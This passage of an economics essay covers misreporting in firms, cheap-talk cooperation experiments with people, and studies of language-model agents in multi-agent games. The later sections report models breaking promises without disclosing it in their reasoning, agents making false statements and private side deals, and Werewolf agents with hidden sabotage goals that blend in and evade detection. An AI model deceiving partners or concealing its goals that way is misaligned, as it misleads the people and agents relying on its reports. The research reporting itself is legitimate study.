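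Alignment and communication probably reinforced each other. Bourke describes a cycle in which less conflict makes colonies more productive and larger. In a large colony each worker has less chance of becoming queen, so conflict falls further and workers specialize more. Signals could speed this up. If a helper raises 1.2 siblings for each offspring she gives up, helping evolves only where mothers mate once. If better coordination raised that number to 1.4, helping could also evolve where mothers mate twice. But the daughters of a twice-mated mother would still be more closely related to their own offspring than to their siblings, so selection would favor those that found an easy way to breed.

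## Misreporting inside firms

A firm can own property, sign contracts and be sued as if it were one person, and its members exchange messages all day. But it lacks the arrangements that align the interests of cells and worker bees. Employees don't descend from one cell, they can leave, and each earns a separate salary. Firms are therefore a good place to study what frequent communication achieves when interests remain partly divided.

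### A forecast of 80

Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 100 units next year and gets $1,000 for every unit above a target. If headquarters sets the target at whatever the manager forecasts, the manager can expect no bonus from an honest forecast of 100, but $20,000 from a forecast of 80.

Headquarters soon learns that managers understate the sales they expect. If it knew that every manager took 20 off the forecast, it could add 20 back and nobody would be misled. The problem is harder when some managers are honest. Suppose half the managers expect to sell 80 and half expect to sell 100, and half of each group forecast 20 less than they expect. Headquarters sets each manager's target at the average sales of all the managers who give the same forecast.

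| Manager | Expected sales | Forecast | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understates | 80 | 60 | 80 | Meets the target |
| Honest | 80 | 80 | 90 | Misses by 10 |
| Understates | 100 | 80 | 90 | $10,000 bonus |
| Honest | 100 | 100 | 100 | Meets the target |

The honest manager in the second row misses the target because other managers lie. The firm also plans for 90 units in both middle rows, so it makes too many for one region and too few for the other. If the honest managers give up on honesty and also subtract 20, headquarters will add 20 to every forecast, and any manager who returns to an honest forecast of 100 will get a target of 120. Unless something makes a false forecast risky or embarrassing, the understatement then keeps growing, as the field officer's exaggeration did.

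Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that superiors and subordinates both lie when setting budgets, and that this destroys the unbiased information a firm needs to coordinate its parts. For example, a boss who expects 100 might demand 120 to leave room for haggling. According to a Management And Accounting Web summary of Jensen's earlier work, managers who learn that such lies are acceptable may go on to mislead customers, suppliers and Wall Street analysts.

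Managers who are asking for money are tempted to do the opposite. GFOA's *Budget Games* (2025), a report from an association of government finance officers, identifies inflated requests as the most common game in budgeting. If a firm used one forecast both to set a manager's target and to decide the manager's funding, the two temptations would push the forecast in opposite directions, but they would cancel out only by luck.

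Jensen's remedy is a bonus that rises in a straight line with results, regardless of the target. If the manager gets $200 for every unit sold, selling 100 units earns $20,000 whatever the forecast was. As the support claim predicts, the manager then has no reason to understate the forecast, even though it reaches headquarters through the same channel as before. However, managers can still gain by padding their requests for funds, and a manager with an easy region earns more for the same work.

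### What gaming costs

A firm's accounts show the date and price of a sale but little trace of a false forecast. Enterprise software, the large systems that companies buy to run their operations, can take years to sell. Kwak (2014), who worked in the industry, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the commission formula is just about the most important thing to its salespeople.

Some of these formulas accelerate, meaning the commission rate rises as a salesperson sells more within a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million and 15% after that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million has a customer willing to pay $400,000 next quarter. If the salesperson waits, the commission is 5% of $400,000, or $20,000. If the salesperson offers the customer 30% off to sign now, the commission is 15% of $280,000, or $42,000, and the firm gives up $120,000 in revenue.

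In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) looked for this pattern in deal pricing at a leading software vendor with an accelerating commission scheme. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them personally. Larkin estimates that the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. The scheme may still have been worthwhile, because steep commissions may also attract better salespeople or make them work harder. But headquarters couldn't easily check whether a particular customer needed the discount, and the estimate shows how much revenue can depend on that.

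A supervisor could check, but supervisors have targets too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to meeting their own quotas. These managers have a personal reason to keep poor performers on the team and lower those employees' quotas. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13% to 15% of decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

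*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2020) reports a more recent experiment, which randomly varied when 294 car dealerships received their sales bonuses. Some got the money afterward, as usual, and others got it in advance and had to return it if they missed their targets. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months, even though behavioral economists had proposed that people would work harder to avoid losing money they already had. Pierce and colleagues attribute at least part of the harm to stronger incentives for gaming. Random assignment makes the fall in sales convincing, but the link to gaming relies on their further analysis.

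### Why a firm may refuse to listen

People inside firms also spend time trying to influence decision-makers. They lobby for promotions and budgets, collect credentials, and look for outside job offers to show their bosses. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts began analyzing these influence activities in the 1980s. In *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (1990), they count the resulting losses among the costs of running an organization.

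Suppose two division managers want the same project, which is worth 40 days of work to each of them. Each manager's chance of getting it equals their share of the total time the two spend lobbying. Each then does best to lobby for 10 days, so the firm loses 20 days of management time. If hearing both sides improves the decision by the equivalent of only 15 days of work, the firm would do better to choose by coin toss and not let either manager lobby.

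Firms can protect themselves from misreporting by restricting who may talk to a decision maker, or by replacing the decision maker's discretion with a fixed rule. Fixed rules work best for choices that matter a lot to employees and little to the firm. An airline, for example, can let flight attendants choose routes in order of seniority. Attendants then have no reason to lobby managers for the flight to Honolulu, because managers don't assign it.

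A chief executive who limits contact with managers can also miss useful information. In a 2013 study of large American companies, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that division managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital for their divisions. These ties were associated with more efficient investment when outsiders had little information about the business, possibly because they helped the executive learn the truth. But they were associated with less efficient investment when oversight of the executive was weak, possibly because they led to favoritism. The ties weren't random, so other differences between the firms may explain some of these results.

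### Letting the manager decide

Headquarters can also stop asking for reports and let the informed manager decide. The model of the field officer and the aid agency shows when this works, if we replace the officer with a manager who always wants to spend *b* more than headquarters wants. Headquarters loses *b*² if the manager decides, and otherwise has to rely on a report that gives only a rough range.

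| Manager's bias, *b* | Ranges the manager can report | Headquarters' loss if it asks | Headquarters' loss if it delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegation is better in every row where the manager's report contains any information. Even at a bias of 0.25, where the report is useless, headquarters loses less by delegating than by guessing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In some cases, giving the decision to an intermediary is better still.

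Dessein found that keeping a veto when delegating usually makes headquarters worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) explain in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* that an agent who expects a veto goes back to distorting information.

Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found in *Communication Breakdown* that asking an expert for advice can be better than delegating the decision when the decision maker doesn't know how biased the expert is. A plausible reason is that headquarters can discount a suspicious report but can't undo a decision it has delegated. Delegation also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the manager still wants to spend *b* too much and now has the authority to do so.

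### Headquarters or the divisions

Delegation is harder when two managers' decisions have to fit together. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought a large company without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a federation of offices. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for decades, gave its divisions wide authority. In 1923 he set up a committee where the divisions' engineers could exchange ideas while each division's manager stayed in control.

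Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, compare the two approaches. In their model, each of two divisions has to choose a product design, *d*. Each manager privately knows the design *θ* that would suit local customers. Division 1 loses

(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *θ*<sub>1</sub>)² + *δ*(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)².

The first term is the loss from a design that doesn't suit the region. The second is the loss from the two divisions having different designs, for example because they then can't share parts, and *δ* measures how much that loss matters. Division 2's loss has the same form. Managers care about both divisions but more about their own. They either report to headquarters, which chooses both designs, or talk to each other and then each choose their own division's design, and in both cases their messages are cheap talk.

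A stronger need to coordinate makes managers exaggerate more to headquarters but less to each other. Headquarters will impose a compromise, so each manager exaggerates how unusual the local customers are. When the two managers make the decisions themselves, both would lose from a clash, so they have more reason to listen to each other and less reason to exaggerate. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases. Losses are fractions of the two regions' combined variance, a measure of how much local needs vary.

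| Weight on own division relative to the other | Need to coordinate, *δ* | Uncertainty left after reports to headquarters | Uncertainty left after talk between divisions | Total loss, headquarters decides | Total loss, divisions decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 4 | 5% | 6% | 0.4955 | 0.4952 |
| 9 times | 0.1 | 2% | 21% | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| 9 times | 1 | 9% | 16% | 0.454 | 0.478 |
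| 9 times | 4 | 12% | 14% | 0.532 | 0.549 |

Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters wants both divisions to do well. Yet in the second row, where headquarters learns nearly everything, the firm does better if the divisions decide, because each manager knows the local market perfectly and rarely needs to know about the other one. How much information people exchange is therefore a poor measure of how well a firm is organized.

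Alonso and colleagues prove that if managers give their own division's profit less than about 1.55 times the weight they give the other's, letting them decide separately is better than deciding centrally, however important coordination is. The advantage can be tiny, as in the first row. Central decisions are better only when the managers' bias and the need to coordinate are both large.

If managers weighed both divisions equally, all reports would be truthful and the two structures would do equally well. Firms could try to achieve this by paying managers for the whole company's results. But managers would then have less reason to work hard for their own divisions, so firms usually accept some bias.

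### Honest reports and what they cost

According to a theorem called the revelation principle, any outcome that people reach at an equilibrium in which they lie can also be reached with truthful reports. So one could argue that lying is never an obstacle to what a group can achieve.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains the proof by imagining a trustworthy mediator who lies on everyone's behalf. Suppose that under a firm's rules, a manager who expects to sell 100 does best to forecast 80, and headquarters responds with a target of 90. The mediator asks the manager for the truth, hears "100", and sets a target of 90. The manager can't gain by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only produce the result of some other forecast, and 80 was already the best forecast.

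The theorem covers only outcomes that some equilibrium can reach, which may not include the one the firm would choose if it knew everything. The honest version also needs payoffs that make honesty the manager's best choice. In 1976 the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed a bonus scheme of this kind that Soviet planners had introduced for factories. For example, a manager might get $200 for each unit forecast, plus $100 for each unit sold above the forecast and minus $300 for each unit below it. A manager who will sell 100 units gets $20,000 by forecasting 100, but $18,000 by forecasting either 80 or 120. The manager will be honest as long as headquarters doesn't use this year's forecast to set harsher terms next year.

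Myerson gives an example, which could describe two divisions trading a component, in which even the best plan that keeps both sides honest loses some of the gains from trade. The component is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, all equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. If a mediator always sets the price halfway between the reported values, a seller whose value is $0 has a reason to lie, because they earn $30 on average by admitting it and $45 by claiming $80.

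| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Splitting the difference | Best symmetric honest plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $100 | Trade at $50 | Trade at $50 |
| $0 | $20 | Trade at $10 | Trade at $20, five times in six |
| $80 | $100 | Trade at $90 | Trade at $80, five times in six |
| $80 | $20 | No trade | No trade |

Under the plan in the last column, the same seller earns $33.33 either way, so has no reason to lie. That money is an information rent, a surplus people collect because they know something others don't. The plan also blocks a worthwhile trade in one of every twelve meetings, which wastes about 5% of the possible gains.

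When the mediator blocks a trade between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer, everyone who has seen the reports knows that the trade would benefit both. But if the mediator allowed it, a seller who expected this would earn $40 by lying and $35 by being honest. Honesty therefore depends on the mediator's commitment to block such trades anyway. Alonso and colleagues assume that firms can't make this kind of commitment, so the revelation principle doesn't apply to their model.

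More communication can also ruin the plan. Myerson notes that the two traders have to report separately. A seller whose own value was $0 and who already knew that the buyer's was $100 would earn $50 by being honest and about $67 by claiming $80. The first section's rough test of unification was whether anyone could gain by misleading another member without being caught. The plan exposes a gap in that test, because nobody gains by lying to this mediator even though the seller still wants a high price and the buyer a low one.

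Payments that make people report honestly may also fail to cover a project's cost. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a method that Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in the 1970s for deciding on shared projects. Suppose a computer system costs 90, and three divisions value it at 50, 40 and 20. The firm buys it if the reported values total more than 90, and each division pays the cost minus what the others reported. No division can gain by lying, because its own report doesn't affect its price. But the payments are 30, 20 and 0, so headquarters has to find the other 40. If it recovered the money by charging divisions more when they reported higher values, they would again have a reason to understate them.

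Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, notes that the principle also assumes that communicating and processing information is free, contracts can be as complicated as necessary, and agents do not collude. If these assumptions hold and the centre can commit, it can copy the results of any decentralized firm by collecting honest reports and issuing instructions. When communication is costly, delegation may do better.

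Information rents can also limit how large a firm grows. Bouvard and colleagues describe a 1995 model by Preston McAfee and John McMillan in which every layer between the people with knowledge and the people in charge must receive its own rent, so a tall hierarchy may be unable to compete with smaller firms. Later researchers found conditions under which extra layers cause no loss. In one arrangement, the firm reimburses middle managers for the rents they pay to the people below them.

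## When free talk raises cooperation: experiments with people and language models

Firms pay for honest reports through bonuses or information rents. Yet people in laboratory experiments often cooperate after a few minutes of free, nonbinding conversation, even when each could earn more by not cooperating. These experiments are the best evidence against the support claim, which holds that a communication channel alone can't make opponents' messages informative.

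### Two kinds of game

How surprising this is depends on the game. The table shows a player's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma from *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) and a stag hunt from *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026). In the stag hunt, four players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if all four take part, and catching a hare alone.

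| Game | Choice | Payoff if all the others cooperate | Payoff if any of the others does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Cooperate | 8 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Defect | 12 | 4 |
| Stag hunt, four players | Hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, four players | Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 4 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. A defector also earns 8 more if the partner cooperates than if the partner defects. Cooperators and defectors therefore both want their partner to believe "I'll cooperate", so the message should carry no information.

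In the stag hunt, a player does best to hunt stag if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag. Players who can't talk may all settle for hares because they doubt one another. But a player who intends to hunt hare earns 3 whatever the others do, so gains nothing by saying "stag". Under the support claim, free talk can therefore work in the stag hunt, where everyone prefers the same outcome, but should fail in the prisoner's dilemma if players care only about their payoffs.

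### How much talk helps people

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but the group does better if everyone cooperates. Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) and a later review by Daniel Balliet pooled decades of experiments on these dilemmas. Sally estimated that talking face to face raised cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points.

Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. People can make the same promises in writing as in speech, so something about meeting in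 person seems to matter too, although the written experiments may have allowed fewer kinds of message.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner studied shared resources such as fisheries and groundwater. Suppose four crews share a fishery where each day of fishing earns 20 minus the total days all four crews fish. Together they would earn the most, 100, by fishing 10 days in total. But each crew bears only part of the loss from its extra days, so together they fish 16 days and earn 64.

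Ostrom and colleagues concluded from their experiments that groups can govern themselves, whereas political theorists have often assumed that people can't keep an agreement to hold back unless an outside authority enforces it. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, some could only sanction one another, and some had one conversation followed by repeated chances to sanction. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom said that isolated, anonymous people overharvest in such experiments, and that merely letting them talk reduces overharvesting and raises their joint earnings, contrary to the predictions of game theory.

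*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later version in which participants moved around a computer screen collecting tokens. The gains from talking lasted after the talking stopped, while costly fines did not improve harvests. In a repeated game, however, people can also punish overharvesting by overharvesting themselves, so the prospect of future rounds may have helped sustain cooperation.

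### Why people keep promises that bind nobody

In Amsterdam, He and colleagues had people play the prisoner's dilemma described above only once, so no later rounds could influence their choices. The two people in every pair met at some point, so reputation outside the laboratory mattered equally in every condition. The results cover 276 people.

| Before choosing | Share who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
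| --- | --- | --- |
| No meeting until afterward | 21% | 4% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% | 8% |
| Two minutes of talk, promises forbidden | 43% | 22% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% | 68% |

When people could talk without restriction, what they said predicted how they acted, even though talk should have been uninformative in this game. Of 74 people, 61 made some kind of promise, and 54 of them kept it. Only three of the 13 who made no promise cooperated.

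Guilt could explain this. Suppose a player who defects on a cooperating partner feels guilt equivalent to losing 6. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 12 − 6 = 6, less than the 8 from cooperating. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is better when

8*p* > 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

Guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so a conversation that makes the partner seem trustworthy can produce cooperation. If the player also loses 2 by breaking a promise, the right-hand side drops by 2 and the condition becomes *p* > 1/3. A promise can therefore both raise the listener's estimate of *p* and lower the speaker's own threshold for cooperating.

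He and colleagues tried to separate these effects by asking people how likely their partner was to cooperate. After unrestricted talk, the average estimate was 70%. People with similar estimates but no chance to make promises would have cooperated about 62% of the time, compared with the actual 77% after talking. The researchers attribute this difference, which is 26% of the total effect of talking, to commitment, and the other 74% to "type recognition", meaning that people learned whether their partner was likely to cooperate.

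This division understates the importance of promises, because a promise is also a good reason to expect cooperation. Type recognition alone doesn't explain cooperation, because someone who cares only about money still earns 4 more by defecting, even when they know their partner will cooperate. The explanation also requires that people prefer not to exploit a cooperator. The estimates may also be partly excuses, since people who had decided to defect could justify it by claiming they expected their partner to defect.

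Group identity is a weaker explanation. Ten seconds of silence is too short to form much of a bond, but two minutes of talk without promises didn't make people more willing to cooperate with a partner they considered equally reliable. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports that talk about the task raised cooperation while unrelated talk did not, and attributes the effect to norms of fairness and trust. In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) also favors norms over group identity.

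Janssen, Lee and Tyson list a better understanding of the problem as one possible explanation. This is plausible for the four crews, who have to work out that 10 days is best and then divide those days among themselves. It can't explain much in Amsterdam, where each person had two options and a table with four entries.

A defender of the support claim can say that guilt is an internal penalty for lying, but someone would have to measure that guilt separately. The experiment did measure general concern for others, using a task in which people divided money between themselves and someone else. Those who chose selfishly in this task cooperated much less than the rest when pairs hadn't met beforehand, but the gap shrank or disappeared in the other conditions. General generosity therefore isn't what made the promises believable. A specific dislike of breaking one's word might be, but the experiment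 did not measure it. The experiment also can't show whether the conversation made selfish people care about their partner, which would count against the fixed-goals claim, or only gave them a promise to keep.

### Public and private messages among language models

With language models, researchers can rerun a game many times and change the communication channel without changing the payoffs. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put five copies of the same model in a group for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could contribute some to a pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 and was then split equally among the five. Each contributed token returns only 0.32 to its contributor, so an agent always earns more by keeping everything, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But if all five contribute everything, each ends the round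 with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. The prompt told every agent to maximize its own earnings.

The table shows how often agents contributed anything at all, with their average contribution in brackets.

| Model | No messages | Private messages only | Public messages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) |
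| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.3) |
| Average | 59% (5.9) | 70% (9.5) | 92% (14.5) |

Public messages more than doubled the average contribution. Private messages helped much less, and Gemini agents did worse with them than without any messages. Seyedin and colleagues think that private messages encourage side deals, while public ones create norms that agents follow.

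The Gemini result is unreliable. In another of their experiments with the same silent condition, Gemini agents contributed 96% of the time instead of 55.5%, and DeepSeek agents 64% instead of 97%. With five runs per condition, differences between runs can be larger than the apparent harm from private messages. The average is more reliable, because it was 63% in that experiment, close to the 59% in the table. The comparison also changes how much agents hear as well as who can see a message, because a public message reaches four agents and a private one reaches only one.

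Some agents were unreliable even when they could talk. About a third of Qwen agents' public statements about what they would contribute were false. One Qwen agent in a group with four Claude agents contributed nearly everything for all 20 rounds, but when a group without a manager contained both Qwen and Grok, those two gradually reduced their contributions toward zero.

Agents used the private channel differently when the payoffs changed. In some groups, they elected a manager who could reward and punish the others. When the researchers paid the manager a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents offered private deals, such as rewards for votes. They never did this when the job was unpaid. Across the experiments, agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

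In a stag hunt, players need to know what the others have heard, because the hunt can fail if even one player has doubts. El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cooperation among four agents rose from 0% to 96.7% when each could broadcast a single word. In their own study, they let each agent see messages from only two of the other three. When the prompt explained this limit, all four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when every agent could see all the messages. When the prompt didn't mention the limit, all four hunted stag in every round.

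The missing messages therefore didn't cause the collapse. El Mir and colleagues suggest that mentioning the limit led agents to treat the unseen player's intentions as a risk. Some of the difference comes from another change in wording, because the prompts that didn't mention the limit also left out the number of players. Even when every message was visible, this shorter prompt raised success from 70% to 100%.

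### Agents that say one thing and do another

El Mir and colleagues also programmed one of the four agents to announce "stag" and always hunt hare. In the first round, 98% of the other agents hunted stag. After this betrayal, 43% hunted stag in the second round and 38% in the fifth, even though the liar made a successful stag hunt impossible. The deceived agents averaged 1.5 per round, half of what they would have earned by hunting hare. The liar earned 3, the same as if it had announced "hare", so the experiment shows how agents respond to a liar but not whether they would lie when they could gain from it.

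In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models would keep a promise when tempted to break it. They told each model that it had publicly announced a certain action, told it what the other players had announced, and then let it choose privately. Across six games, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. When they did, most models usually did not mention it in their stated reasoning.

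Some of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, each player loses 5 unless somebody volunteers. A volunteer gets 0, and the others get 1. If two players have said they will volunteer, one of them can back out and get 1 instead of 0 without hurting anyone. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, and 38% of the time when benefiting meant harming the group.

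The people in Amsterdam broke only 7 of their 61 promises (11%), but they had chosen to make those promises and made them face to face. Shi and colleagues assigned the models their promises and told them to maximize their payoff. They also tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones no sensible group would make, so 56.6% is a poor estimate of how often models would break promises in ordinary use.

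Players can discover a broken promise by comparing it with what happened next, but a hidden goal is harder to spot. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied hidden goals in Werewolf, a party game in which six villagers try to identify and vote out two secret werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. One villager, the seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the doctor, can protect someone. When every player pursued its normal goal, the villagers won about 71% of games.

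The researchers then changed one player's goal. A villager whose only goal was its own survival lowered the village's win rate by about 14 points on average. With 30 games per condition, this effect was statistically clear in only a few cases. A seer secretly working for the werewolves lowered the win rate by as much as 57 points. The altered agents' private reasoning fell into distinct groups according to their goals, but their public statements looked much like everyone else's. Other players mostly failed to identify them, even when prompted to consider the possibility.

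Similar wording is a crude measure of concealment, because a true accusation and a false one can use the same words. Some differences were also visible in public, as seers that cared only about survival revealed their role in 20% of their statements, compared with 36% for loyal seers. Still, the experiment is a clear case of deception through an open channel, because every player could speak to the whole group and the saboteurs used that access to blend in.

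Talk can also help rivals coordinate to reduce the damage from a conflict without ending it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents built industries and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere. Letting them declare future attacks lowered the risk of extinction, but they continued to attack one another, and some made false declarations even when they had not been given permission to lie.

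### Payoffs in a prompt

Talk sometimes changes models' behavior in ways that have little to do with the payoffs. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in 19,200 matches. Without messages, the models switched between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each model could send one sentence before choosing, the figure fell to 18.9%.

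Agents choosing by coin flip would switch only half the time, so the silent agents, who switched more often, were following some pattern. Two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, alternated between cooperation and defection nearly every round, even in a game where cooperating always paid more. Messages reduced their switching by 83 and 74 points, and that of the other two models by only 15 and 8, so most of the average reduction came from stopping this alternation. Switching fell about as much in the prisoner's dilemma as in the stag hunt, and cooperation rose in all four games, although the payoffs give agents a reason to believe each other in only some of them.

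A language model doesn't receive the tokens it wins. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, Claude and GPT-4o agents in groups that couldn't talk gave away half their tokens despite being told to maximize their own earnings, while Qwen agents with the same payoffs gave nothing. The difference must come from the models, most likely from their training. A trained habit of cooperating or keeping promises can have the same effect as guilt in people, in which case the payoff table describes what the experimenters told the agents to pursue better than what drives them. Successful free talk in such a game therefore doesn't refute the support claim, nor do broken promises confirm it.

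People also bring habits into the laboratory. In everyday life, people who break their word can lose friends and jobs, so a habit of keeping promises might persist in a single game, even when breaking one would earn 4 more. Larger stakes could weaken that habit. Simin He and colleagues note that two studies of television game shows found no correlation between partners' choices, although the partners could talk freely, whereas unrestricted talk in Amsterdam produced a clear correlation.

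Most of the games with language models lasted 20 rounds or fewer, and none of the studies included the strongest models available in late 2026. A better test would train agents on the payoffs over many thousands of prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, no record of past behavior and the chance to talk freely. If only habit makes their promises informative, agents that break them will score higher and training will gradually remove the habit. If the promises stayed informative, that would be strong evidence against the support claim.

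## How AI agents could come to share interests

Developers can set the goals of AI agents directly. They can copy an agent, train several together, or replace two agents with one, so groups of AIs might become unified in ways that firms can't.

In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the merged company's employees still have their own goals. Two AIs could instead build a third AI and give it everything they own. The new AI would maximize a weighted average of their utilities, which are numbers for how much each of them values every outcome. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it.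 Dai concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

AIs that can modify themselves could each adopt the combined utility instead, and a trusted third party could check that they all did. Dai pointed out that this might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai described a way for AI agents to share interests that doesn't require explicit utilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. If every worker were an AI aligned with the chief executive, the company would avoid the costs of differing values, such as audits and costly signals, and could grow much larger.

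### Copies with different jobs

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers and pass what they learn back to the original. The copies would have no goals that conflicted with the firm's. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. He also expects a worse conflict between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

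Copies of a model start with the same skills and habits, but they can have different goals. Suppose one copy represents the buyer of a house and another represents the seller. They have identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), but every dollar the first copy saves the buyer is a dollar less for the seller. The silent Qwen Plus agents that gave nothing to their common pool were also five copies of one model, each told to maximize its own earnings.

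It makes no genetic difference which cell in a clonal body reproduces. Copies of an AI, by contrast, are indifferent about which of them succeeds only if their training or instructions make them so. Dai's argument therefore applies to copies that serve one person, but not to copies that serve rival clients.

### Joint rewards and shared weights

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares a single AGI with a group of AGIs that can do the same amount of intellectual work. Developers train the parts of a single AGI together on one objective but train the members of a collective individually, so the members cooperate only when their own incentives favor it. Ngo expects a collective to be less goal-directed than a single AGI because its members may pursue different goals, but he warns that competition among them could make the whole group behave dangerously.

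Developers could instead reward every member for the group's results. Suppose ten agents look for faults in a program. If each earns a point only for the faults it repairs itself, an agent gains by keeping quiet about a fault it can't repair yet. If all ten earn a point whenever anyone repairs a fault, the agent gains by telling the others. Firms hesitate to pay employees this way because the employees may then work less hard. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI agents need not dislike work, so developers may be able to prevent shirking through how they design rewards.

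It is harder to work out which agent deserves the credit. If the ten agents' contributions vary equally and independently, each agent's work accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the shared reward. Ngo describes a related problem, in which an agent that starts learning a new skill gets in the others' way. This lowers the group's reward, so the agent learns to stop trying.

A shared reward also doesn't guarantee a shared goal. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers can't be sure what a trained network is optimizing. One agent might learn to value repaired programs, while another learns to value a high repair count, and they would disagree as soon as someone found a way to inflate the count.

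Agents can also share what they have learned by copying weights or internal states. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI increasingly turns local knowledge, such as a café manager's sense of the neighborhood's tastes, into data that headquarters can copy. In their model with two managers, central ownership is then more productive than local ownership whenever

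*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Here *λ* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment, and *α* is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. If *α* is 0.2, any *λ* above 1.6 is enough. Central ownership gives headquarters the information and the physical assets that go with it, but it doesn't change anyone's goals. Managers and headquarters still invest for their own benefit and divide the proceeds according to what each contributes.

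| Route | What the agents share | What can still diverge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying one model | Information, skills and trained habits | Instructions, clients, memories and later training |
| Training on a joint reward | The reward, and perhaps goals | What each agent learns to value, and its later tasks |
| Sharing weights or internal states | Information and skills, and perhaps goals | Whatever each agent learns separately afterward |
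| Building a successor | Goals, if the construction works | The goals the agents agreed on and the goals the successor actually has |

### The bargain before a merger

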